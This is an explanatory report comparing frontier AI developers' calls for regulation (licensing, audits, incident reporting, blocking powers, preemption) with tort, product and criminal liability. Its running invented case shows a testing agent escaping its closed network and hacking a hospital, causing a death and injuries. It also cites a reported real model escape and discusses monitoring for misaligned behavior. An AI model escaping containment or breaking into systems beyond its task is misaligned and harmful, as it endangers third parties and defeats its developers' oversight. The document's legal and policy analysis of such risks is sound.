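# AI developers' calls for regulation compared with liability for their own conduct

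## What it means to be regulated and what it means to be liable

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Recent statutes define them by computing power and often by revenue. These companies have asked governments to regulate them since 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for binding rules. They mostly ask for ex ante regulation, which sets rules a company must follow before any harm occurs, such as testing, disclosure, audits or licensing. Liability is legal responsibility for harm or wrongdoing, which courts enforce with damages, injunctions or punishment.

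Lawmakers can adopt regulation and liability rules independently, and they often draft them separately. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that on one Wednesday in October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks.

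In the United States, liability for injuring people comes mostly from tort law, which judges in the fifty states have built up case by case. It applies to everybody by default. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a developer owes a duty of reasonable care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. Regulation, however, exists only where a legislature or an agency has written it. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier-AI laws by October 2026, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

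### An agent breaks into a hospital

An invented case shows how each form of law works. A developer in California is testing an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on computers by itself, some months before release. To measure its hacking skill, testers give it a target on a closed network. The agent finds a flaw in the barrier around that network, reaches the internet, breaks into a nearby hospital's scheduling system and overwrites three days of appointments. One patient misses dialysis and dies, and four more suffer lasting injuries because their operations come too late. The hospital spends $2 million restoring the system and loses a week's income. Nobody at the developer told the agent to leave the closed network, and nobody noticed for two days that it had left.

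The escape, at least, is plausible. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law-review article by Ramakrishnan, notes that an internally deployed model has already escaped and hacked into another company.

### What regulators could do

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, consists mostly of disclosure duties. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it uses frontier models internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal risk assessments and report "critical safety incidents" to that office by set deadlines. The law firm ZwillGen describes such an incident as model behavior that causes or materially risks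 death, serious injury or loss of control. The hospital break-in involves all three, so the developer must report it.

A breach of these duties carries a civil penalty, which a company pays to the government for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2026) caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and lets only the state Attorney General sue for it. The Attorney General would have to prove, for example, that the developer filed no report or broke its own published framework, but would not have to prove anything about the patient's death. If the developer reported on time and faithfully followed its framework, it may owe nothing, even if the framework was weak on containment.

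The families cannot sue for the penalty themselves because SB 53 gives them no private right of action, which is the right of an injured person, and not only the government, to sue under a statute. It does give whistleblowers that right, so an engineer the company fired for warning about the barrier might have a claim.

In an audit, an outside examiner checks the developer's practice against its documents or a statutory standard. A draft House bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). To help the hospital, an audit would have to come before the test. An examiner who tried the barrier then might have found the flaw, and would have had to show only that the barrier fell short of the standard. The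 consequences for the developer would depend on the statute, and could range from an embarrassing report to an order to stop.

Licensing requires a company to get permission from regulators before it develops or deploys certain systems. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) compares this to the approval drug makers need from the Food and Drug Administration. Licensing reverses the burden of proof, because the developer has to satisfy the agency and the agency does not have to prove anything at the outset. A licence that covers only public release does not apply to a test that took place months earlier. If the licence covers development, the agency could suspend it, and the company would lose the use of the model until the licence was restored.

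A government power to block a model is lighter for most companies, since a release goes ahead unless officials step in. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted such a power in September 2026, in a draft that would also create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Officials would have to show that the agent met the statute's test for an unsafe model, which should not be hard after the break-in. The developer could lose the whole product, which may hurt far more than a $1 million penalty if the company has spent heavily on one model, but the patients would still receive nothing.

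### What courts could do

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* lists compensatory damages, punitive damages and injunctions as the remedies in tort. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The hospital, the patients or a state attorney general with a suitable claim could ask for one. They would normally have to show unlawful conduct, a continuing threat, and harm that money alone cannot put right. If the court granted the injunction, the developer would have to stop its hacking tests or rebuild the barrier before running more.

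Government orders can reach further than that. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, records that the Federal Trade Commission has in some cases required companies to destroy algorithms they built with unlawfully obtained data. The hospital case involves no such data, but these orders show that a developer can lose the model itself.

The patients' best claim for damages is negligence, which is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan calls ordinary negligence the only sort of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The patients would have to prove that they were owed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming them, and that a breach of that duty caused them damage.

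Duty should be easy to establish, because the general duty covers foreseeable physical injury, and a company that has itself warned about escaping agents will struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. On breach, Weil expects courts to ask only whether the company used well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built such a system at all. This limit does little harm to the patients' case, because their complaint is about a faulty barrier. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 California statute that bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense.

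Causation is harder to prove. The patients must show that the careless part of the developer's conduct, and not just the agent, caused their injury, for instance by showing that another week of checks would have found the flaw. Weil has argued that plaintiffs will often fail at this step because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that courts have often relaxed this kind of proof. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 appeal, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular type of accident, and that accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. A weak barrier is careless because an agent might get through it, so Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger argument on these facts, though it would be harder to make if a longer chain of events had led to the harm.

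The developer would then owe compensation for the death and the injuries, and possibly punitive damages if its records show that it knew about the flaw and ran the test anyway. A company that cannot pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it, but a frontier developer could pay damages for five victims. The hospital has a weaker claim than its patients because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. It may not recover the lost week's income, and its recovery of the $2 million could depend on whether a court counts overwritten records as damaged property.

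Product liability law holds makers responsible for harm from defective products. A plaintiff must generally prove that the defendant sold a product commercially, that its manufacture, design or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the injury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). Many courts have held that software is not a "product". In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), however, a federal trial court treated a chatbot as a product for claims that arose from its design, and dismissed the parts that rested on what the chatbot expressed. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model state bill that would settle the question by classifying frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

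The patients face an earlier problem because nobody sold the agent. Ramakrishnan argues that product liability covers only sale or distribution, so it does not cover internal use, theft of model weights or many open-source releases. If the developer had sold the agent to a travel company, and the agent had carried out the same break-in while working there, the patients could at least have argued that it was defective and sought the same damages as in negligence.

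Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. Parts of product liability are strict, and so is the older rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which Weil illustrates in *Your AI Breaks It?* with a neighbor's dynamite and pet tiger. Under that rule, the patients could hold even a careful developer liable by proving only that testing a hacking agent is abnormally dangerous and that the testing injured them.

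Courts are slow to add to the list of such activities. They weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Courts also typically refuse to apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, but this agent was still the developer's own when it escaped. That favors the patients here, although it defeats the product claim.

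Criminal punishment needs a prosecutor, proof beyond reasonable doubt and usually mens rea, the state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, that a crime requires. The first offense in the federal computer-crime statute, U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* (2015), concerns a person who "knowingly accessed a computer without authorization" to obtain government secrets, and the offenses closer to a hospital break-in also require a knowing or intentional act. Here the agent accessed the system, and no human at the company knew. A conviction could mean fines for the company and prison for an individual, but on these facts a prosecutor would have trouble finding a person with the required state of mind. That state of mind would be easier to prove if an engineer had watched the agent enter the hospital's system and let it run.

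### Where regulation and liability meet

A breach of regulation can help a private plaintiff win. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts often treat the violation of a statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect victims from the sort of harm that followed. When the evidence is conclusive, lawyers call it negligence per se. LSU Law Center's *Negligence Per Se* gives the example of a driver who hits a child at night with the headlights off, and adds that the plaintiff can rely on the broken rule even if no court or agency has punished the driver. The patients could likewise rely on a binding containment rule that no regulator had ever enforced.

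Negligence per se requires a binding rule. Recommendations and guidance that impose no specific duty are not enough, according to the notes to a North Carolina jury instruction, UNC School of Government's *102.12 Negligence Issue*, and a safety statute can provide that violating it is not negligence in itself. Nonbinding standards still count in an ordinary negligence claim. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in this way, because US courts measure a defendant's care against reasonable practice.

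Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, unless a legislature has specified otherwise. *California SB 53* (2025) is consistent with this. It imposes new transparency duties, but the California Legislature also states in the bill's findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

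### Five questions to ask of any proposal

The same points repeatedly determined the outcome for the developer and the patients, and a reader can ask about them when assessing any bill or company plan.

1. **What conduct is covered?** A rule about released models misses a test. A rule limited to critical harm, meaning a statute's threshold for catastrophe (usually a number of deaths or serious injuries or a sum of property damage), could miss one death and four injuries.
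2. **Who can enforce it?** SB 53's penalties belong to the Attorney General alone. Negligence belongs to the patients.
3. **What must be proved?** This runs from a late report, through carelessness or a defect, to a guilty mind.
4. **What is at stake?** A penalty with a fixed ceiling, damages that grow with the injuries, the release of a model and a prison term are very different prospects for a company.
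5. **What other law is displaced?** A bill can create a strong new duty and, some pages later, remove the negligence claim on which the patients were relying.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It is express when a federal statute states it, and otherwise implied. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides implied preemption into field preemption, where federal rules are so pervasive that they leave no room for state rules, and conflict preemption, where a company cannot obey both laws or where state law obstructs a federal purpose. Small differences in wording decide cases. The Supreme Court generally reads a ban on state "requirements" as covering court-made duties such as negligence, but it read "a law or regulation" in a boating statute as covering only what legislatures and agencies enact. The House draft of June 2026 would bar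 states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A federal law can also set a minimum standard and let states go further. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill of 2025, would do this, overriding state law only where the two conflict, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025).

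A savings clause states which existing laws and claims a new statute leaves in force. Some provide that nothing in the statute preempts certain state laws, some that complying with federal rules does not relieve a company of liability under state law, and some that existing remedies continue. None of these clauses guarantees that a claim will survive. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the federal car-safety statute had a clause of the second kind, and the Supreme Court relied on it in holding that the statute did not expressly preempt an injured person's claim. But the Court then held that the claim was preempted because it conflicted with federal safety rules. If a federal standard deliberately let AI developers choose among several containment methods, and the patients argued that only one of them was reasonable, the developer would cite *Geier* even if the statute had a savings clause.

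A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this immunity the "carrot", offered in exchange for measures such as third-party audits and disclosures. Under a broad safe harbor, a developer that passed an audit the month before could defeat the patients' claims even though its barrier failed, so the conditions need close reading. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures are entitled to make compliance a shield but advise them to do so carefully. Few respondents to NTIA's request for public comments on AI accountability addressed safe harbors. Some of those who did doubted that companies should have one for harm from their AI systems, and a number wanted protection for researchers who evaluate AI systems in good faith, such as an outsider who had probed the developer's barrier and found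 the flaw first.

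## Establishing what each developer has asked for

Developers have made their requests in testimony, policy papers and blog posts, and the five questions used to assess a bill also apply to these documents. Most of what the companies have written concerns duties and regulators. It often leaves out lawsuits or covers them in a sentence or two. Silence about liability is poor evidence of whether a company supports or opposes it. Negligence law already applies to developers, so a company that is content with it has no need to ask for it, and a company that hopes to escape lawsuits can also say nothing.

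### The licensing proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. Senator Dick Durbin remarked that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman gave three:

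1. A new agency would license AI development above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before deployment, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet.
3. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

Altman intended the licence for future systems rather than the products of the day. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that it would be needed as companies headed toward artificial general intelligence, which he thought might take a long time. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems a law should cover, Altman said a threshold of computing power would be easiest to write, but he would prefer one based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping create new biological agents. He wanted start-ups, open-source developers and individual researchers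 to work under lighter rules.

Senator Lindsey Graham argued that companies would have a strong incentive to behave well if an agency could put them out of business by withdrawing a licence, and Altman agreed: "Clearly that should be part of what an agency can do". Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023) identified licensing as the clearest difference between OpenAI and IBM, the other company at the hearing. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and thought that licences should "potentially" apply to some types of AI. Axios also warned that a new agency might struggle to get enough staff and money, as existing agencies already did.

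Altman was much vaguer about lawsuits. Several senators regretted how Section 230 had worked out. This 1996 statute shields online platforms from most claims over what their users post. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming that protection and that Section 230 was probably the wrong framework for AI. When Graham asked whether he could sue OpenAI if its tool harmed him, Altman began to say that this was beyond his legal knowledge, then, when pressed, said that companies should have clear responsibility. He told Durbin that he did not yet know the right answer, that companies like his bear "a lot of responsibility for the tools that we put out", and that users and the businesses in between bear some too.

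Later Graham said that people can sue the maker of a ladder that fails, and that standards for ladders also exist. Altman said this was why OpenAI agreed with him, though it is hard to tell whether he was endorsing lawsuits, standards or both. Montgomery, who had resisted the agency, was more definite about liability, saying IBM wanted it to depend on whether a company had taken reasonable care, which is close to the negligence standard courts already use.

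On May 25, nine days after the hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published the company's five-point blueprint, *Governing AI* (2023). He wanted existing law to govern most uses of AI, and a new agency to license the most capable models and impose obligations on the data centers that run them. AI systems controlling infrastructure such as the electrical grid would need "safety brakes" and would run only in licensed data centers. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023) noted that the call echoed OpenAI's, and that OpenAI had received $10 billion from Microsoft, so the two requests were not entirely independent. Smith wrote in the foreword that no company or product should be above the law, which commits Microsoft to obeying whatever the law is but does not settle who should be able to sue.

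Google disagreed about the agency, saying in comments to NTIA that June that it preferred a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement to a "Department of AI". Under that arrangement, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would inform each sector's regulators. In testimony to the Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful models.

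Anthropic then asked for less than that for some time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company worried that laws written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. It decided transparency was the right thing to ask for at the time. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes a plan from that period under which developers would publish how they manage risk, the law would forbid them to lie about compliance, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it also listed monetary penalties among the bill's features. So Anthropic had accepted civil penalties before it asked for any power to stop a release.

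### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dated June 2, 2026, proposes a federal law modeled on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. This is quite different from asking for a licence. Under the method, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states converge on common rules and Congress then adopts them for the whole country.

Under OpenAI's plan, companies would test their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. They would add safeguards, explain how they had managed the remaining risk, and publish their safety frameworks and reports on how they evaluate models and decide to deploy them. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. OpenAI also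 asks for security around unreleased model weights, whistleblower protections, and a duty to report critical safety incidents.

The duty to report incidents covers "deployed models". In the hypothetical hospital case, the agent was months from release, so its developer could argue that it had nothing to report. However, OpenAI also proposes periodic assessments of powerful models in internal use and of how companies monitor them. An assessor might have caught the faulty barrier.

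OpenAI wanted the regulator to be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted a civilian office to evaluate the risks, whereas the White House had just put the National Security Agency in charge of doing so.

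Under the central procedure OpenAI proposes, Congress would first give CAISI a permanent legal basis, money, staff and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would study a model's capabilities and safeguards and could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

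OpenAI gives three reasons for not letting CAISI delay a release beyond a deadline. It says that a new institution has to build expertise before it takes on large powers, that slow evaluations could interfere with releasing models step by step and learning from each release, and that it would prefer several evaluators to a "single institutional gatekeeper". These reasons are not unreasonable, but the CAISI it proposes would have much less power than the agency it accepted in 2023, which could have closed the company down.

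*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is a clause-by-clause critique, written for the Institute for Security + Technology, of OpenAI's document of the same title. Khan argues that an evaluator that cannot refuse permission is not really a gate. She compares CAISI's role to that of a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its faults) with a disclosure requirement attached. She thinks the deadline makes this worse, because the rule binds least when CAISI is busiest, and she would prefer a time-limited extension rather than automatic permission. She also grants that OpenAI's design has some value because it avoids putting one government censor between a company and its product.

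The disclosure requirement may have more force than this suggests. If CAISI recommends a safeguard, the developer publicly declines to add it, and somebody is hurt in the way CAISI predicted, the injured person's lawyer has a government warning and a written refusal. Those are very good evidence in a negligence case, provided the injured person can still bring one.

OpenAI asks for "enforceable consequences" for companies that fail to meet their transparency, reporting and safety obligations, but does not specify who would enforce them or how large any penalty should be. Since it wants Congress to build on SB 53 and the two other state laws, civil penalties like California's are a natural guess, though the blueprint does not commit OpenAI to them.

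### OpenAI's sentence on liability

In the blueprint's only sentence on liability, OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" and wants liability law to maintain accountability for "severe harms".

This commitment rules out a law that gives developers complete immunity, but the word "blanket" leaves room for a safe harbor with conditions, such as one for companies that pass an audit. OpenAI does not define "severe harms," which could mean only catastrophes and so exclude the hospital patients. It also does not say who could sue or what they would have to prove.

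Khan calls the sentence "a stance rather than a standard". She points out that liability regimes usually depend on conduct, such as negligence or recklessness, while OpenAI's wording depends on how bad the harm was, so significant but lesser harms might go without a remedy. She says that to make the sentence workable, Congress would have to decide the standard of care, who has standing to sue, and whether a company that follows the framework gets a safe harbor or only some evidence that it took due care. The last choice could decide the hospital patients' case, since only a safe harbor would block their claims outright.

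The sentence also has to be read alongside OpenAI's March 2025 request for liability protection and SB 3444, an Illinois bill disputed mainly over its protection of developers from liability. OpenAI also wants Congress, once a comprehensive federal law is in place, to preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". Negligence law is not obviously of that kind, since it applies to everyone and was not developed with AI in mind. But OpenAI does not exclude negligence suits from preemption, and Khan expects years of litigation over the phrase unless Congress defines it precisely.

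The blogger thezvi was more favorable. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he read the plan as an exchange in which developers accept safeguards and Congress overrides the states on frontier safety. He thought it could be the "Minimum Viable Deal" if the details turned out well. He listed liability without blanket safe harbors among the things OpenAI was offering, so the deal's value depends partly on how that offer would be written into law.

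OpenAI published a broader policy agenda the day after the date on the blueprint. In it, OpenAI (2026) supports "enforceable accountability" for developers that fail in their safety and security responsibilities. The word "liability" appears only in a passage on child sexual abuse material, where OpenAI wants the law to be clear about people who intentionally produce or solicit it. OpenAI also wants to criminalize distributing synthetic intimate images without consent and to strengthen remedies for victims. Both are requests to punish people who misuse AI. OpenAI takes no position in either document on whether prosecutors should be able to charge a developer or its executives.

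A month later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, came closest to stating a general view. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that CAISI could help to prevent harm before it occurs, "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". This does not reject lawsuits, since Lehane wrote "primarily" and almost anyone would rather prevent a disaster than pay damages for it. Still, he ranks prevention well ahead, and the measures he wants states to enact are safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He describes other provisions as additions that legislators make to win votes, and warns against "policy creep". A new right to sue would presumably count as one of these additions, although Lehane does not mention one.

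### The September call for mandatory requirements

OpenAI went further on September 9, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned. He argued that OpenAI's new Astra model and early signs that AI was speeding up AI research had made the matter more urgent. The rules would cover the few well-resourced frontier laboratories and exempt start-ups, small developers and academic researchers. He also asked for shared standards on when companies should slow or stop development, an idea that OpenAI had mentioned only briefly in June.

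The attitude to state law is warmer too. Until Congress acts, Lehane wrote, states should keep raising the bar, and OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, which had passed the legislature and were waiting for the governor:

- SB 813, on designating independent organizations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, on the registration and independence of AI auditors
- SB 1119, on companion chatbots used by children and teenagers
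- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic DNA

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of these but reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. A developer's older statement about a bill may therefore no longer reflect its position.

Lehane wants the law to require developers to monitor for misaligned behavior, meaning a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established limits. He also wants it to require a developer to notify another organization promptly in writing if a model in development or testing gets past that organization's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information.

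That describes the hospital case almost exactly, and it closes the gap that the June plan left by limiting incident reports to deployed models. It would also help the hospital and its patients in court, since nobody can sue over a break-in without finding out who was behind it, though Lehane does not make that connection. He names no sanction for a company that fails to send the notice or breaks any other part of the national requirements, and he never mentions liability, damages or prosecution. He refers readers back to the June blueprint as the path to a federal law, so the sentence about blanket safe harbors seems to remain OpenAI's position.

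He ends by promising to support proposals that raise standards, even if OpenAI would have designed them differently. A bill with liability provisions would be a good test of this broad promise.

### Anthropic's framework and the aviation model

Anthropic published its plan eight days after OpenAI's, together with Amodei's essay. Amodei writes that the risks have become clear enough to justify going beyond transparency. He compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly, and he uses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his example of how to regulate them. Frontier models, like airplanes, would undergo technical testing and auditing, and the authorities would block or reverse the release of any that fell short of high safety standards.

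In the essay's section on regulation, Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could run the tests itself or authorize and inspect private evaluators. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei adds that stricter measures may be needed if AI comes to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft.

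He does not discuss damages, lawsuits or prosecution in that section, and the analogy does not settle the matter. It does show that a licensing regime can coexist with lawsuits, since aircraft makers need the FAA's approval for their designs and victims' families can still sue them after a crash.

Anthropic (2026) sets out its detailed proposal in the Advanced AI Framework. The rules would apply to developers that build models requiring more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train (a count of the arithmetic involved) and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would not cover university laboratories or most start-ups.

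A company within the rules would have these duties:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, name the executive accountable for it, and certify compliance every year
- publish a risk report every six months, covering the models it sells and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally
- publish a "system card" of test results with each significantly more capable or less protected model
- let at least one independent evaluator examine its models and unredacted reports, and publish a review
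- secure its weights and development systems and test those defenses regularly
- report critical safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days
- give staff anonymous channels for raising concerns, and never retaliate against them

Anthropic's definition of an incident includes loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and it also covers unreleased models, so the hospital break-in qualifies. The evaluators would also be more independent than ordinary auditors, at least if legislators adopt Anthropic's suggestions that the government rate evaluators and that highly rated ones be randomly assigned to developers. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer hires its own auditor, and Khan raises the usual objection that the audited company pays for the audit.

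Anthropic distinguishes the enforcement measures it recommends from those it only offers as possibilities, a distinction news summaries can easily blur. It recommends banning intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, and imposing civil penalties on companies that fail to run the required evaluations, publish a framework or report incidents. The penalties would increase with repeated violations and with the company's global annual revenue. Anthropic gives no percentage, but the link to revenue is important because a fixed maximum like California's matters less to a company as it grows.

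Anthropic lists the power to stop a release under "possible approaches". In the approach it describes, an unnamed agency would review the published reports for specific violations: a missing report or evaluation, an evaluator who was unqualified, had a stake in the result, or had too little time or access, or a finding that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further models until it had corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

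Anthropic lists several limits that legislators might put on this power. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, with a faster procedure when catastrophe is imminent. It might have to act on the listed violations rather than its own view of the risk. Developers could get quick judicial review. Anthropic says that policymakers can combine these limits and could start with a lighter version. Amodei is firmer in his essay, where he says outright that the government should have the power to block a model. Anthropic seems to want such a power to exist and to be flexible about its strength. All the remedies except fines apply to deployment, so it is unclear whether they would let an agency halt an internal test like the one that reached the hospital.

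### What Anthropic wrote about state claims

Anthropic is more specific than OpenAI about existing liability, which it addresses in its passage on preemption. Anthropic argues that Congress should leave state law alone unless it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the framework. Even then, federal law should displace state law only on the functions it has taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing or the licensing of evaluators. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's web summary of its plans, calls this "surgical" preemption and gives child safety and consumer protection as subjects that should stay with the states.

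Outside those functions, Anthropic says, federal law should not preempt "state statutory or common-law claims", which include negligence. It adds that complying with the federal regime should not in itself give a company "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. That would preserve the courts' usual approach to compliance, so the developer in the hospital case could not defeat the patients' claims merely by showing that it had filed every report and passed every evaluation.

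This commitment has limits. Anthropic would keep the claims that state law already allows but does not ask for new ones. It proposes no private right of action for people harmed by a breach of the federal rules, no strict liability, and no criminal offense for companies or executives. A patient who cannot prove causation today still could not, unless the published reports supplied the missing evidence. The passage is also about federal law, so a state legislature could give developers its own safe harbor without contradicting it.

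In their published positions, the two companies differ over existing claims as well as over blocking releases. OpenAI opposes blanket protection but leaves partial protection open, while Anthropic rejects even a presumption in the developer's favor. Each company's lobbying, including an Anthropic draft that leaked in October, is separate evidence about how firmly it holds these positions.

### Where the other developers stand

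The current positions of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI are much less clear. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, published a paper of policy ideas in July 2026. Lehane praised it that month while discussing international standards, alongside Altman's proposal for a US-led forum that would set standards and share the technology with countries and companies that follow the rules. He said the heads of the leading laboratories had also discussed the need for an international framework at a G7 meeting some weeks earlier. Interest in common standards is little evidence of what penalty Google DeepMind thinks a breach should carry, or who it thinks should be able to sue.

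Microsoft's 2023 blueprint predates the three state laws and every federal bill now under discussion. It is good evidence that Microsoft once asked for an agency and licences, but weak evidence of what the company would support today.

In 2025, Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that the European Union had drawn up to help developers comply with its AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Meta's refusal suggests some resistance to detailed rules for developers, but a company can object to a European code and still accept an American testing law. The code also does not cover damages in American courts. For any of these four companies, a statement on the bill in question would be better evidence of its position than its general reputation.

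| Developer | Request | Sanction | Position on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Licensing agency, safety tests before release, independent audits | Loss of the licence | Companies bear responsibility, and so do users; no claim to Section 230 protection |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Mandatory testing by CAISI without a power to block; disclosure, audits, incident reports; preemption of overlapping state laws | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount | Accountability for severe harms; no "blanket" safe harbors; nothing on prosecuting developers |
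| Anthropic, 2026 | Independent evaluation, risk reports, incident reports; government power to block or deter releases | Civil penalties that rise with revenue and repetition; possible bans on deployment | Keep state claims; compliance gives no immunity or presumption; no new right to sue and no new crime |
| Microsoft, 2023 | New agency, licences for the most capable models | Licensing, with no penalty specified | General commitment to the rule of law; current position unclear |
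| Google DeepMind | Common international standards under discussion in 2026; Google preferred existing regulators in 2023 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Unclear; refused to sign the EU code in 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Unclear; signed only the safety chapter of the EU code in 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |

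## Reading the penalties: who enforces the rules and what a breach costs

OpenAI asks Congress for "enforceable consequences" and Anthropic asks for civil penalties that grow with revenue, but neither company proposes a figure, so legislators have to choose one. The figure usually appears near the end of a set of duties, under a heading such as "civil penalty", "enforcement" or "violations", and is easy to miss in a sixty-page bill.

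A reader who has found the penalty clause should check which duties it covers, who can bring a case, how large the penalty can be, and how violations are counted, which is easy to overlook. If the maximum is $1 million per violation, a company that ignores a rule for a year faces up to $1 million if the whole year counts as one violation, and up to $365 million if each day counts separately. Other texts set the maximum as a share of the company's turnover (its total revenue). If an official can stop a release or shut down a model, that power may be in a separate section that doesn't mention penalties.

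### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

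1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports.

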